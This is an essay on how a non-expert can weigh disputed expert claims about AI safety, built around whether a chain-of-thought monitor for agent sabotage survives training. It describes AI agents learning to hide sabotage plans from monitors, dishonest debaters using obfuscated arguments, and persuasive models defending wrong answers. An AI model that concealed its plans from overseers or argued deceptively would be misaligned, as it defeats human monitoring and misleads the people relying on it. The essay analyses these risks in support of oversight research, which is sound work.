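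He makes an exception for decisions that experts have not publicly discussed, where people may have to think for themselves, and nobody has polled the experts on this particular monitor. He makes another for cases where experts are too biased to apply good methods, provided that ordinary people are less biased. So besides accusing AI companies' researchers of bias, the officer would need some reason to think that he is less biased himself, such as having no stake in the result. If the officer suspends judgement, he still has to decide whether to fund the monitor, and declining has consequences too.

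### Taking the argument apart

Few people are equally bad at judging every part of an argument. The officer can find the parts within his reach by restating the nine pages as numbered steps:

1. Companies will keep training their agents until the monitor raises few alarms.
2. An agent can avoid alarms by planning no sabotage or by leaving its plans out of what it writes.
3. The training rewards both equally.
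4. So agents that would plan sabotage will learn to leave the plans out.
5. So the monitor will report fewer problems whether or not there are fewer.

He then checks which steps the conclusion depends on by supposing each in turn to be false. He can follow the reasoning in steps 2 and 3 himself. Step 4 doesn't follow from them, because two habits can earn the same reward but differ in how easy they are to learn. It needs a further premise about how readily agents learn concealment, so the officer now knows what to ask an expert. Step 1 is also essential, since the argument fails if companies never train their agents against the monitor. The foundation might be able to make avoiding such training a condition of the grant.

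Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, lets mathematicians type "sorry" in place of a step they have not yet proved, then checks the rest as if that step were established. The officer can likewise write "on the stranger's word" beside step 1 of his list and "not established" beside step 4. If he later learns how companies train their agents, he will know which part of his view to revise.

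He should next look for the best published reply and see which step it disputes. He shouldn't simply side with whoever wrote last, as Alexander's experience shows. A reply that disputes step 4 with evidence matters a great deal, but a correction to a date on page six may not matter at all. He should also check the original before accepting a critic's summary of it. The charity researcher Karnofsky (2021) writes in *Minimal-trust investigations* that he often traces such summaries to their source and is surprised by how often they misrepresent people. If there is no reply, it may only mean that few people have read the nine pages. It would be more telling if a famous argument still had no good reply after ten years.

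Sometimes the officer and his colleagues will try to write down why the renowned researcher thinks the monitor would survive such training, and fail to think of any plausible reason. They may then assume that she must have one because she is very clever, and move on. If every foundation does this, the whole field can end up repeating a claim that nobody understands. Clever people make mistakes, particularly outside their speciality, and the officer's failure to find a reason is some evidence that she has made one. He can ask her to explain. If she is too busy, he can look for a less famous researcher who holds the same view and whose reasons may be easier to question. Until someone supplies reasons, he should count her endorsement once, as testimony, and not also credit her with an argument he has never seen.

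### Digging deep in one place

Karnofsky estimates that 99% of what he believes rests on trust. For example, he brushes his teeth twice a day but has never read a study on it. But he recommends an occasional minimal-trust investigation, in which a person studies one narrow question without relying on other people's judgement until they can keep up with experts on it. This takes far more work than reading both sides of a debate.

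Karnofsky's main example is an investigation of insecticide-treated bed nets by GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. The usual argument for the nets was that rigorous trials had shown they prevent malaria deaths, saving 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children protected. Karnofsky read the review behind that figure and many of the original studies. In some of the trials, staff had visited homes daily or weekly to check that people were using the nets, which modern charities don't do. The last randomised trial had ended in 2001, and mosquitoes might have become resistant to the insecticide since then. None of the trials had tested the long-lasting nets that charities now hand out. Some of the data on falling malaria were estimates that assumed the nets worked. GiveWell had to look separately for evidence on present-day use and resistance. The case for nets held up fairly well,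 but Karnofsky says that most such investigations end in much more doubt.

An investigation like this can also help a person decide whom to trust. Karnofsky studies a small part of a subject thoroughly, looks for people who reason well about it, and gives their views more weight on the rest of the subject. He judges them on thoughtfulness and openness to questions, not on whether they agree with him, because he may have misunderstood the part he studied. For the officer, the obvious part to study is step 4. He might spend two days reading every experiment he can find on whether agents learn to hide their plans, then see whether the researcher or the stranger describes those experiments more accurately.

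### Checking a sample of claims

Epistemic spot checks take much less effort. The blogger Elizabeth van Nostrand developed them for non-fiction books. She checks whether some of a book's claims are true and treats the result as a guide to the rest.

Suppose that careful authors get 5% of their claims wrong and careless ones 25%. The officer checks ten claims from the nine pages and finds no errors. A careful author would produce that result with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, and a careless one with probability 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%. The likelihood ratio is about 11 to 1 in favour of "careful", which raises even odds to 91%. If he finds two errors, the ratio is

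(0.05² × 0.95⁸) ÷ (0.25² × 0.75⁸) ≈ 0.27,

or about 4 to 1 in favour of "careless". One error leaves him with a ratio of about 1.7 to 1 for "careful", so a single mistake is no reason to dismiss an author. These figures assume that he picks the claims at random and can tell which are false.

Readers without background knowledge can check a claim and still wrongly accept it. In *What Comes After Epistemic Spot Checks* (2019), van Nostrand describes checking the claim that nobody built ships larger than the Romans' until the fifteenth century. A web search appeared to confirm it, and three other people who checked it that way accepted it. She caught the error only because she knew enough about medieval China to look up Chinese ships, which had surpassed Roman ones in size about a century earlier. The claims a layperson can check quickly are mostly simple facts, and an author can get those right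 but be wrong about harder matters. Thoroughly checking one paragraph of a published paper took her between 10 and 20 hours.

A random sample can also miss a crucial claim. If the nine pages contain 60 claims and the conclusion depends on one of them, ten random checks will miss that one five times in six. So the officer should always check that claim and use the random sample only to judge the author, because even a careful author can be wrong about the crucial claim. The reference entry *Epistemic Spot Check* lists a December 2023 essay in which a writer called titotal disputes a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky about "covalently bonded equivalents of biology". If titotal is right, readers should trust Yudkowsky less on chemistry, but his arguments for AI risk that don't depend on the claim are unaffected.

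Checking a sample of an author's claims won't reveal what the author has left out. Van Nostrand checked claims from two books on the collapse of the western Roman empire, and nearly all of them held up in both. Kyle Harper's *The Fate of Rome* blames plague and climate, while Bryan Ward-Perkins's *The Fall of Rome* largely dismisses plague as a cause. The word "plague" appears 651 times in Harper's book and 6 times in Ward-Perkins's. A reader who had checked only one of the books would have had good reason to trust its facts but would not have known that the other explanation existed.

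### Hearing two sides argue

One remedy for omissions is to have an opponent point them out. Researchers have tested this as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In these experiments, two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a person who couldn't settle the question alone picks a winner. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a person hears one AI adviser argue for an answer the experimenters assigned.

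In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories the judges had not read. The AI debaters had the text and could quote from it, and a tool confirmed which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the correct answer from two options 60% of the time with no help, 78% after hearing one adviser, and 88% after a debate. The debates made them almost as accurate as people who had read the story, who scored about 89% in earlier work. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who only read a transcript.

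The genuine quotations probably explain much of this success. Khan and colleagues note that without them, a debater could have invented a different story and the judge could not have known. The judges were also missing only information, whereas a layperson reading about AI safety may lack the training to follow the reasoning.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 68 judges with strong opinions on COVID-19, half of whom accepted the scientific mainstream and half of whom were sceptical of it. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 70% in 448 debate sessions, but slipped from 61% to 60% in 448 sessions with a single adviser. Debate had a clear advantage among the mainstream judges, while its advantage among the sceptics was about five points, which could be chance. A single adviser was most harmful to judges who had started out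 right. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer, only 49% of them kept their correct view.

In both studies, the adviser was wrong half the time by design. This is a harsh test, because people usually consult advisers who are right more often than that. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used an AI model that was right on three questions out of four. The 192 participants answered questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. All of them could question the model, and half first read its arguments for both answers. Those who read both sides were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Reading both sides did help when the model was wrong, but participants would have scored 75% by accepting all of the model's answers. In a second study, people researched a model's answers online and became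 more confident in them, even the wrong ones.

The most recent test, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), involved 507 people and ten scientific and technological topics that few members of the public know about, such as mirror life. The team arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about their topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while accuracy with one adviser barely changed, from 51% to 49%. The debate group started lower and so had more room to improve. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, gave 65%, but letting judges discuss the debate added nothing. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be chance. Newer models have overtaken both.

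| Experiment | Questions about | After hearing two sides | After one adviser | Adviser right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Unread stories | 88% | 78% | Half the time |
| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 | 70% | 60% | Half the time |
| Recchia and colleagues | Law, medicine, Lojban | 73% | 69% | Three-quarters of the time |
| Carro and colleagues | Little-known science | 58% | 49% | Half the time |

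The two-sided groups did better every time, but the size of the advantage depends on how often the adviser is right. In the COVID-19 study, judges were right in 84% of sessions when their adviser was right and in 37% when the adviser was wrong. If they had responded the same way to an adviser who was right 70% of the time, their accuracy would have been 0.7 × 84% + 0.3 × 37%, or about 70%, the same as with debate. Hearing an opponent therefore helps most when there is little reason to trust the adviser, as with a company that is selling the monitor. It also helps to require evidence that anyone can verify. If the officer has the researcher and the stranger debate about the monitor, he should ask both to cite trials whose results he can read.

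Confident judges were also more often right in Carro and colleagues' experiment. Those who put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in the same groups. A layperson who still feels unsure after hearing both sides therefore has good reason to.

### Arguments too long to check

Debate can fail even when both sides are skilled and the judge is careful. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, ran debates between people on physics problems and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody could locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

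They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematical tests can prove that such a number has smaller factors without finding them. The honest debater presents one of these tests and a proof that it works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it, so it has none at all. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't say which without finding a factor, which would take far too much computation. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the honest proof must contain an error, without identifying it. Any step the judge checks in the honest argument will be correct, but so will almost every step in the dishonest one.

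A judge might see through this example because the two arguments look so different, but Barnes and Christiano found that the physics versions were much harder to tell apart. In their recipe, the debater repeatedly asserts supporting claims, each of which is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong, about five of ten such claims will be false on average, and the debater need not know which. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explains that this lets a dishonest debater force a draw under rules that make a debater lose if they can't identify a flaw in the opponent's argument.

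An honest expert may be justified in being 90% confident because of long experience, yet be unable to write out an argument that a layperson could verify at every step. If the expert tries, the argument may be long and fragile, and an opponent can truthfully say that it probably contains a mistake. For example, if an argument has 20 steps and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is only 36%.

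So Barnes and Christiano would trust an argument only if it is short enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough to survive several. The officer can ask whether the stranger's conclusion would still hold if three of its twenty supporting points failed. A spot check is a reasonable test if it would, but if the conclusion depends on all twenty points, finding that ten are correct gives little assurance.

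*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. A prover that has hidden a flaw it can't locate itself can't do this reliably, so on average it loses. The method works only for stable arguments, whose conclusions don't change when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly, and it rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct.

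That paper also shows how hard such checking is. An early version defined stability wrongly, which left an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who became co-authors found and fixed it, and the corrected version is dated July 2026. A layperson who checked the early version's references and arithmetic would have had little chance of noticing the error.

### When fluent argument is cheap

AI models can now produce arguments that sound expert in seconds, and making them more convincing doesn't necessarily make them more truthful. Khan and colleagues had models write several versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive. When two models debated each other this way, judges became more accurate. When a judge heard only one model, the judge became less accurate as the model became more persuasive, because the models improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. The judges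 in that part of the study were also AI models.

Rahman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI models were also highly persuasive in one-to-one conversation, especially when they tailored their arguments to the listener's background. In the COVID-19 experiment, mainstream judges who began and ended with the wrong answer became about 20 points more confident in it after hearing one adviser, compared with about 10 after a debate. So a listener who feels more confident after a fluent conversation may be no closer to the truth.

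Good prose used to be stronger evidence that its author was careful. To use invented numbers, if 80% of careful authors could write nine clear, well-organised pages with references, and only 20% of careless ones had the skill and patience, polish had a likelihood ratio of 4. It would raise a 50% probability that the author was careful to 80%. If AI models now let 70% of careless authors do the same, the ratio is 80/70, or about 1.1, and the probability rises only to 53%. Whatever the true numbers, the ratio must fall if careless authors gain more from the technology than careful ones do.

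Spot checks become somewhat less useful for the same reason. A careless author can have a model correct the names, dates and quotations before publishing, which are the claims a layperson is most likely to check. The officer would then find ten correct facts and still know little about whether agents learn to hide their plans.

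## Working out who is an expert on the question

The officer can't check for himself how readily agents learn to hide their plans, so on that point he has to rely on either the renowned researcher or the stranger, who contradict each other. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) calls this the novice/two-expert problem: how can a layperson reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, without becoming an expert?

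The question goes back to Plato. In his writing, Socrates wonders whether someone who isn't a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman compares the layperson to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Goldman looks for similar checks on people who claim to know a subject.

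Alvin Goldman defines an expert as someone with a substantial stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to reach true answers to new questions. He treats a reputation for knowledge as a separate thing. Grundmann, in *Experts*, objects that this definition counts the wrong people as experts. He imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but gets correct answers whenever he asks a friend who is a world-famous mathematician. Max has plenty of true beliefs, but he isn't a mathematician. So Grundmann requires an expert to have more evidence than most people, to reason from it better than they do, and to reach judgements that are good by an absolute standard. The phrenologist Franz Gall failed the last test, because the shape of a skull doesn't reveal a personality, however long someone studies skulls. Long-range forecasts about AI raise the same doubt, because the person who has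 studied the question longest may still be unreliable.

### Different questions have different experts

"AI safety" covers several questions, and knowing the answer to one helps little with some of the others. The dispute about the monitor involves at least four of these questions.

| Question | In the monitor dispute | Who is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| How models work | How readily do agents learn to leave plans out of their writing? | Researchers who train models and study what they learn |
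| Whether a safety method works | Does the monitor catch agents that try to evade it? | People who have built monitors or tried to defeat them |
| How fast AI will progress | How soon will agents be able to fool this monitor? | People who measure AI's abilities over time, and forecasters with good records |
| What a policy would do | If the law required monitors, would companies train agents against them? | Economists, lawyers and officials who study how firms respond to rules |

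The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls it epistemic trespassing when experts pass judgement outside their own field, as when a computer scientist announces that regulation would ruin the industry or an economist announces that language models can't plan. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, limits the term to people who settle a question on their own assessment of the evidence, so it doesn't cover asking critical questions about another field or repeating what its experts say. Ballantyne allows that a trespasser's skills sometimes transfer, but Levy thinks trespassers are usually much less reliable than the field's own experts.

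It can be hard to tell who is trespassing. One philosopher gives the example of William Happer, a physicist who denies that people are causing climate change. Levy replies that climate science draws heavily on physics, so Happer's profession doesn't settle whether he is trespassing. The borders of AI safety are just as blurred, so a person's past work is a better guide to their expertise than their profession. If the researcher has spent her career on how models learn and has never tried to defeat a monitor, her opinion deserves more weight on the first row of the table than on the second.

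Some people understand a field well without working in it. In *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, a paper for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, the science journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025) describes a distinction made by Harry Collins and Robert Evans of Cardiff University. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field, while people with interactional expertise can only discuss it competently with those who do. A policy analyst who has talked for years with people who build AI monitors may have interactional expertise. The analyst could then judge a proposed law better than the builders could, if the analyst also knows how companies respond to laws.

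### Goldman's sources of evidence

Goldman lists five things a layperson can look at: the arguments the two experts exchange, agreement from other experts, other experts' appraisals (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

Goldman calls a statement in an expert's argument esoteric if only specialists can assess it, and exoteric if anyone can. The nine pages contain both kinds. The officer can check whether a cited report exists, but not whether its training method resembles what companies do. When the important steps are esoteric, he can't judge the argument directly.

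But the officer may still learn something from how the argument goes. Suppose he asks the researcher and the stranger to exchange letters. She answers each of the stranger's objections, but the stranger never replies to her point that a company could keep a second monitor out of the training and use it to check the first. The officer may have no idea whether her answers are right. Goldman calls her advantage dialectical superiority and thinks it is an inconclusive sign that she knows more. The officer infers from her performance that she has more expertise, and from that that she is more likely to be right. Goldman puts less trust in quick and smooth answers, because coached witnesses give those too.

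Other philosophers doubt that even dialectical superiority is good evidence of expertise. Grundmann points out that a quack may debate as well as a real expert, or better, and that a layperson would need expertise to count only the good replies. Levy expects a well-prepared debater to outperform a genuine expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater. According to Jon Kåre Time, the philosopher K. R. Harris suggests that a talent for rebuttal can even be a warning sign, since flat-earthers have it. Some experts would also lose a debate. The mathematician Ramanujan, for example, found correct solutions to many difficult problems without having proofs.

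These objections are strongest when the officer is responding to general fluency, and weaker when one side fails to supply something specific that should be easy to supply. If the stranger says that experiments have shown agents hiding their plans but can't name one experiment after being asked twice, the officer can notice that without training.

Agreement from other people who have tested monitors would support the researcher's opinion if they hadn't just copied it. Credentials are an indirect form of agreement. Goldman assumes that established authorities certify people who have mastered the methods and facts those authorities consider fundamental, so a credential is only as reliable as the authorities who grant it. He cites Robyn Dawes, who argued that the mental health profession's expertise was scientifically doubtful despite its credentials. Long disputes usually have people with impressive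 credentials on both sides. Levy's example is Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who became an ally of the campaign to cast doubt on climate science. Credentials can also go out of date. Grundmann mentions Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS. The researcher's prizes give the officer good evidence that she understood machine learning when she won them, but little evidence about how companies will behave once a monitor starts to delay their products.

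Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence, because a statement that only experts can judge today can become one that laypeople can check later. Few people can now work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must know something others don't. Proven experts can then vouch for the people they have trained, so a few good track records can support trust in many people.

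The officer has to be careful about what a track record shows. Levy gives the example of a mechanic who replaces a customer's brake pads. If the new pads work, the customer knows the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, a company may have installed fifty monitors that run without trouble. That shows it can install the software, but the officer can't tell from it whether any agent attempted sabotage or whether the monitors would have caught it.

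### When only experts can recognise experts

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if only its experts can tell who else is an expert. Car repair is not a cognitive island, because the owner can tell whether the car runs. In a field where outsiders can't check the results, they seem to need expertise before they can choose an expert. Grundmann explains that experts have an advantage because they can judge other people by comparing those people's answers with their own. A layperson either has no answers to compare or has answers that may be badly wrong. A layperson who uses this method anyway will pick the people who already agree with him.

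Only some claims in AI safety can be checked today. We can count how many planted acts of sabotage a monitor catches in a trial, but not yet how many it would catch from a future agent more capable than the monitor's designers. Someone deciding whose views on future agents to trust can give more weight to people who correctly predicted trial results. This assumes that skill at predicting trials carries over to predicting future agents, which is plausible but unproven.

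Levy proposes giving up on the novice/two-expert problem. He agrees that Goldman's criteria track real differences between good and bad experts, but argues that laypeople can't apply them when it matters. When most climate scientists agree, the dissenters call it groupthink. To judge that charge, a layperson would have to know how far climate scientists ought to rely on one another, which takes detailed knowledge of the field. When one side accuses the other of corrupt funding, the other side makes the same accusation. A layperson who rules on these questions is doing what a trespassing expert does, with even less relevant knowledge.

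Levy argues that people use the criteria only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts well-known universities will trust their professors, while someone who distrusts those universities will use the same criteria to choose different experts. He advises people to "trust well" but admits that this may not be very useful advice. He would rather change people's surroundings so that reliable sources are easier to recognise. When towns grew too large for buyers to know sellers personally, trade associations and stock exchanges helped buyers judge which sellers to trust. The foundation could do something similar for monitors by paying an independent group to test them all in the same way and publish every result.

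Levy's argument is most convincing for long-running disputes in which organised groups have had years to imitate the signs of expertise. He reasons that if a criterion could settle such a dispute, people would already have used it. That doesn't apply to a dispute that began last week, in which perhaps nobody has looked up the stranger's references. A clue can also be useful without settling the dispute. A likelihood ratio of 2 would move the officer from 50% to 67%, and Levy accepts that the criteria filter out some unreliable testimony. But his argument is a reason to avoid high confidence. If the officer has reached 95% based on credentials and debating manner, he is probably overconfident.

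Grundmann takes a position in between, proposing that laypeople treat membership in the scientific community as a sign of minimal expertise and then follow the view that most members share. This works only while science is functioning properly, with open competition and no excluded positions. He gives Lysenkoism, the Soviet doctrine on heredity, as a case where these conditions failed. The method suits climate science better than AI safety, because much of the work on AI safety appears in company reports and on internet forums, many of the people who know most about the leading models work for the companies that make them, and there is no shared view to follow on the largest questions.

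### What AI researchers know about safety research

People often assume that experts on AI are also experts on its dangers. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by asking AI experts what they believed about the risks and which ideas from safety research they knew. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied.

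Their opinions formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about these risks.

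Many of Field's respondents knew little of the safety literature. Of them, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Geoffrey Hinton's argument about subgoals is a version of this idea. Similarly, 58% had at most heard of scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. The least concerned respondents tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

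Field suggests that some scepticism comes from ignorance of the research. If so, the officer should give less weight to a sceptical machine learning professor who has never come across the arguments she rejects. But concern about AI may also lead people to read the research. Someone who finds the idea of an AI takeover silly has little reason to learn the vocabulary, just as most people who reject astrology can't explain its technical terms. Either explanation would leave sceptics less familiar with the research, as Field found, so the finding gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

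The link is also fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. About half of the respondents (51%) expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, though only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Field also gave each respondent a short passage to read, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article, but opinions barely changed. This counts slightly against the view that sceptics only need to hear the arguments. However, a few minutes' reading is a poor substitute for learning a field, and 24 of the 111 respondents dropped out before the final part of the survey.

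Safety researchers made up only 9% of respondents, or about ten people, and most came from one fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. Every average that Field reports for their beliefs is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered those questions. Nobody knows how the 90% who didn't reply would have answered, though Field thinks people already interested in safety may have been more likely to respond.

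The safety researchers also had gaps in their knowledge. They were less familiar than the others with some standard machine learning tools, such as Markov random fields. When a safety researcher and an engineer disagree about a monitor, each may know something the other doesn't.

People also choose their fields, and this can produce a consensus without any new evidence. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 young researchers are worried about AI. A hundred of the worried ones and 20 of the others go into safety research, and nobody changes their mind. Then 100 of the 120 safety researchers are worried, or 83%, compared with 100 of the other 880, or 11%. The worry came before the research in this case, but an outsider might conclude that studying AI closely makes people worry. The officer can partly correct for this by asking people what they thought before they entered the field. The opinions of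 those who changed their minds after studying it, in either direction, are more informative than the opinions of those who still think what they thought when they arrived.

AI companies select people too. Suppose a company surveys its own staff and the public, and finds that 80% of the staff but only 30% of the public expect AI to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize within five years. The staff may know more, since they watch new models being built. People who expect great things from AI may also be more likely to apply for a job there, and employees who own shares have a reason to hope the forecast is right. The survey couldn't separate these causes, so the officer should not treat the 80% as if each employee had investigated the question from a neutral starting point.

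### Interests on every side

Goldman reports a study of published economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Of the analyses funded by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

Suppose that both kinds of sponsor looked at equally good drugs, that 38% of the drugs deserved an unfavourable report, and that no drug received one undeservedly. The company-funded analyses then criticised only 5 of every 38 drugs that deserved it. Before reading any analysis, a reader should think a drug has a 62% chance of being good. A company-funded analysis that avoids an unfavourable conclusion raises that chance to only 65% (62/95), while an unfavourable one would show that the drug is not good. Part of the real gap between sponsors may have an innocent cause, since companies may mostly pay for analyses of drugs that already look promising.

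In the AI debate, nearly everyone with relevant knowledge has something at stake. Employees who hold shares in an AI company gain if investors believe its products are powerful and manageable. Academics have reputations tied to the methods and positions they have defended, and Levy notes that many scientists also depend on grants for part or all of their salaries. Safety organisations often rely on philanthropists who want to prevent catastrophes, so they could lose their funding if the danger were found to be small. Campaigners need their supporters to stay alarmed, whether about AI or about regulation. Anyone who hopes for a grant from the officer's own foundation also has a reason to praise the kind of project it likes.

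Few of these people lie. Their interests more often affect which questions they study and how hard they look for mistakes in results they welcome. Goldman thinks that a bias shared by a whole field matters more than an individual's financial interest, because it is harder for outsiders to see. If everyone the officer consults depends on the same few donors, they may all exaggerate in the same direction, and consulting more of them won't reveal the bias.

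Having a stake in a question doesn't make someone wrong, and people without one often know less about it. The officer should keep listening to people with a stake and adjust the likelihood ratio he gives their statements. Suppose that a scientist at the company that sells the monitor would praise it with probability 0.95 if it works and 0.8 if it doesn't. The ratio is about 1.2, so her praise should raise his confidence that it works from 50% to only 54%. A statement against her interest would count for more, because people seldom make one unless it is true. She might tell him that the monitor fails with probability 0.2 if it does fail, since she could lose her job for speaking up, and with probability 0.01 if it works. The ratio is then 20, which should raise his confidence that it fails from 50% to 95%.

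People disagree about whether an AI company's warnings about its own technology are statements against interest. Such warnings can frighten customers and invite regulation. If warnings could only hurt the company, perhaps 30% of companies with dangerous technology and 3% of those with safe technology would issue them, a ratio of 10. But a warning can also lead investors to think the product is very powerful, attract recruits who care about safety, or build support for rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. If 60% of companies with dangerous technology and 40% of those with safe technology would issue one for these reasons, the ratio is only 1.5. If the odds of danger were even beforehand, a warning would raise the probability of danger to 91% in the first case and 60% in the second.

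The officer can narrow this range by considering how much a particular warning could hurt whoever gives it. A company loses little by making a general remark about risks to humanity. It stands to lose more when it publishes a test that its own model failed, delays a product, or supports a rule that would restrict it as much as its competitors. Its critics can speak against their own interest too, as a safety organisation does when it reports that a danger is smaller than it used to claim, or a well-known sceptic does by conceding that a safeguard failed.

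### What citizens and journalists can check

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic than Levy about laypeople. According to Jon Kåre Time, she thinks that anyone with an ordinary education and internet access can judge whom to trust on scientific questions. She would have them check how much relevant research a person has done, with leading researchers in the field ranked highest and people with no training lowest. She would then have them look for signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest, plagiarism, misleading quotations and false accounts of opponents' views, and see how the person responds to criticism. In Anderson's example, someone says that no fossils show one species turning into another. A palaeontologist replies by describing a series of fossils that leads from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the first speaker simply repeats the claim. Readers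 can see that the first speaker hasn't answered the palaeontologist, even if they know no biology.

These checks are practical in debates about AI, because anyone can compare the researcher's summary of the nine pages with the pages themselves, or see whether the stranger corrected a mistake after a reader pointed it out. Failing a check can be a good reason to stop relying on someone, but passing doesn't prove that they are right, since honest and courteous people are often mistaken.

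Anderson's remaining advice is to follow the scientific consensus and suspend judgement where there is none. On the largest questions about AI, that would mean suspending judgement indefinitely. Vanessa Schipani, a philosopher who has also worked as a fact-checker, argues that consensus is rare in the areas of science that matter most to policy. She would instead ask whether scientists change their claims when new evidence arrives, and whether they are open about the value judgements in their advice. For example, a researcher may recommend the monitor because she thinks missed sabotage is far worse than a false alarm. A reader who weighs those harms differently can accept all her facts and still reject her recommendation.

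Some checks need only a search engine. In 1999 the South African president, Thabo Mbeki, decided not to give the drug AZT to pregnant women with HIV, citing a large scientific literature on its dangers. Critical papers existed, but Collins argues that anyone who could search a medical database would have seen that most were out of date and hardly any new ones were appearing. A leading critic of the drug had claimed that nobody had proved HIV exists. Dates matter at least as much in AI, because a confidently written article may rest on experiments with models that companies replaced a year ago.

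Journalists can also ask experts about each other. Kai Kupferschmidt, who writes about infectious diseases for *Science*, keeps interviewing people until he stops hearing anything new. He can't tell which of ten virologists is the best, but he can find ten whom their colleagues respect and ask what they think of a claim one of them has made. The journalism scholar Zvi Reich recommends a "shadow board", a standing group of specialists whom a reporter consults before deciding whether there is a story. For AI safety, the board should have at least one person for each row of the table above, and its members should not all work for AI companies or all depend on the same donors. Reich has become less hopeful about methods for judging experts from outside, and now says they work only "arbitrarily". The political philosopher Alfred Moore told *Time* there are no shortcuts, because any reporter who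 decides whom to quote is already judging the experts.

Most US voters doubt that the heads of AI companies will put the good of society first, according to Johnson's opinion article *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (2026). Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports an early October survey in which slightly more people trusted the Democrats than the Republicans to handle AI, but many trusted neither party or were unsure.

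People's answers about AI in general depend on how the question is worded. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer. Navigator Research asked whether people viewed AI favourably and found an almost even split, 46% to 45%. A month earlier, the split was 42% to 51%.

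The media researcher Rasmus Kleis Nielsen points out in *Joining Council of Europe Expert Committee on media regulation and platforms* that such surveys measure whether people trust something, not whether they should. The same caution applies to polls about danger. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a possible threat to human survival. That figure is weak evidence about the threat, since few of the people polled have studied it. The same poll found that 86% support independent safety standards for AI companies, and public opinion deserves more weight on this question. Experts can estimate how much a standard would reduce the danger and what it would cost, but they have no special knowledge of how much danger other people should be willing to accept.

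## Reading a person's record of predictions

Goldman thought that a track record may be a layperson's best evidence about an expert. In AI safety, someone usually has to piece the record together first. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, tried to do this for part of Eliezer Yudkowsky's career. Yudkowsky had begun saying publicly that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's, was virtually certain to kill everyone. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) worried that newcomers were adopting Yudkowsky's view out of respect for him, and argued that his earlier predictions didn't justify so much trust.

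Two of Garfinkel's six examples are predictions that failed. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive by 2010. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

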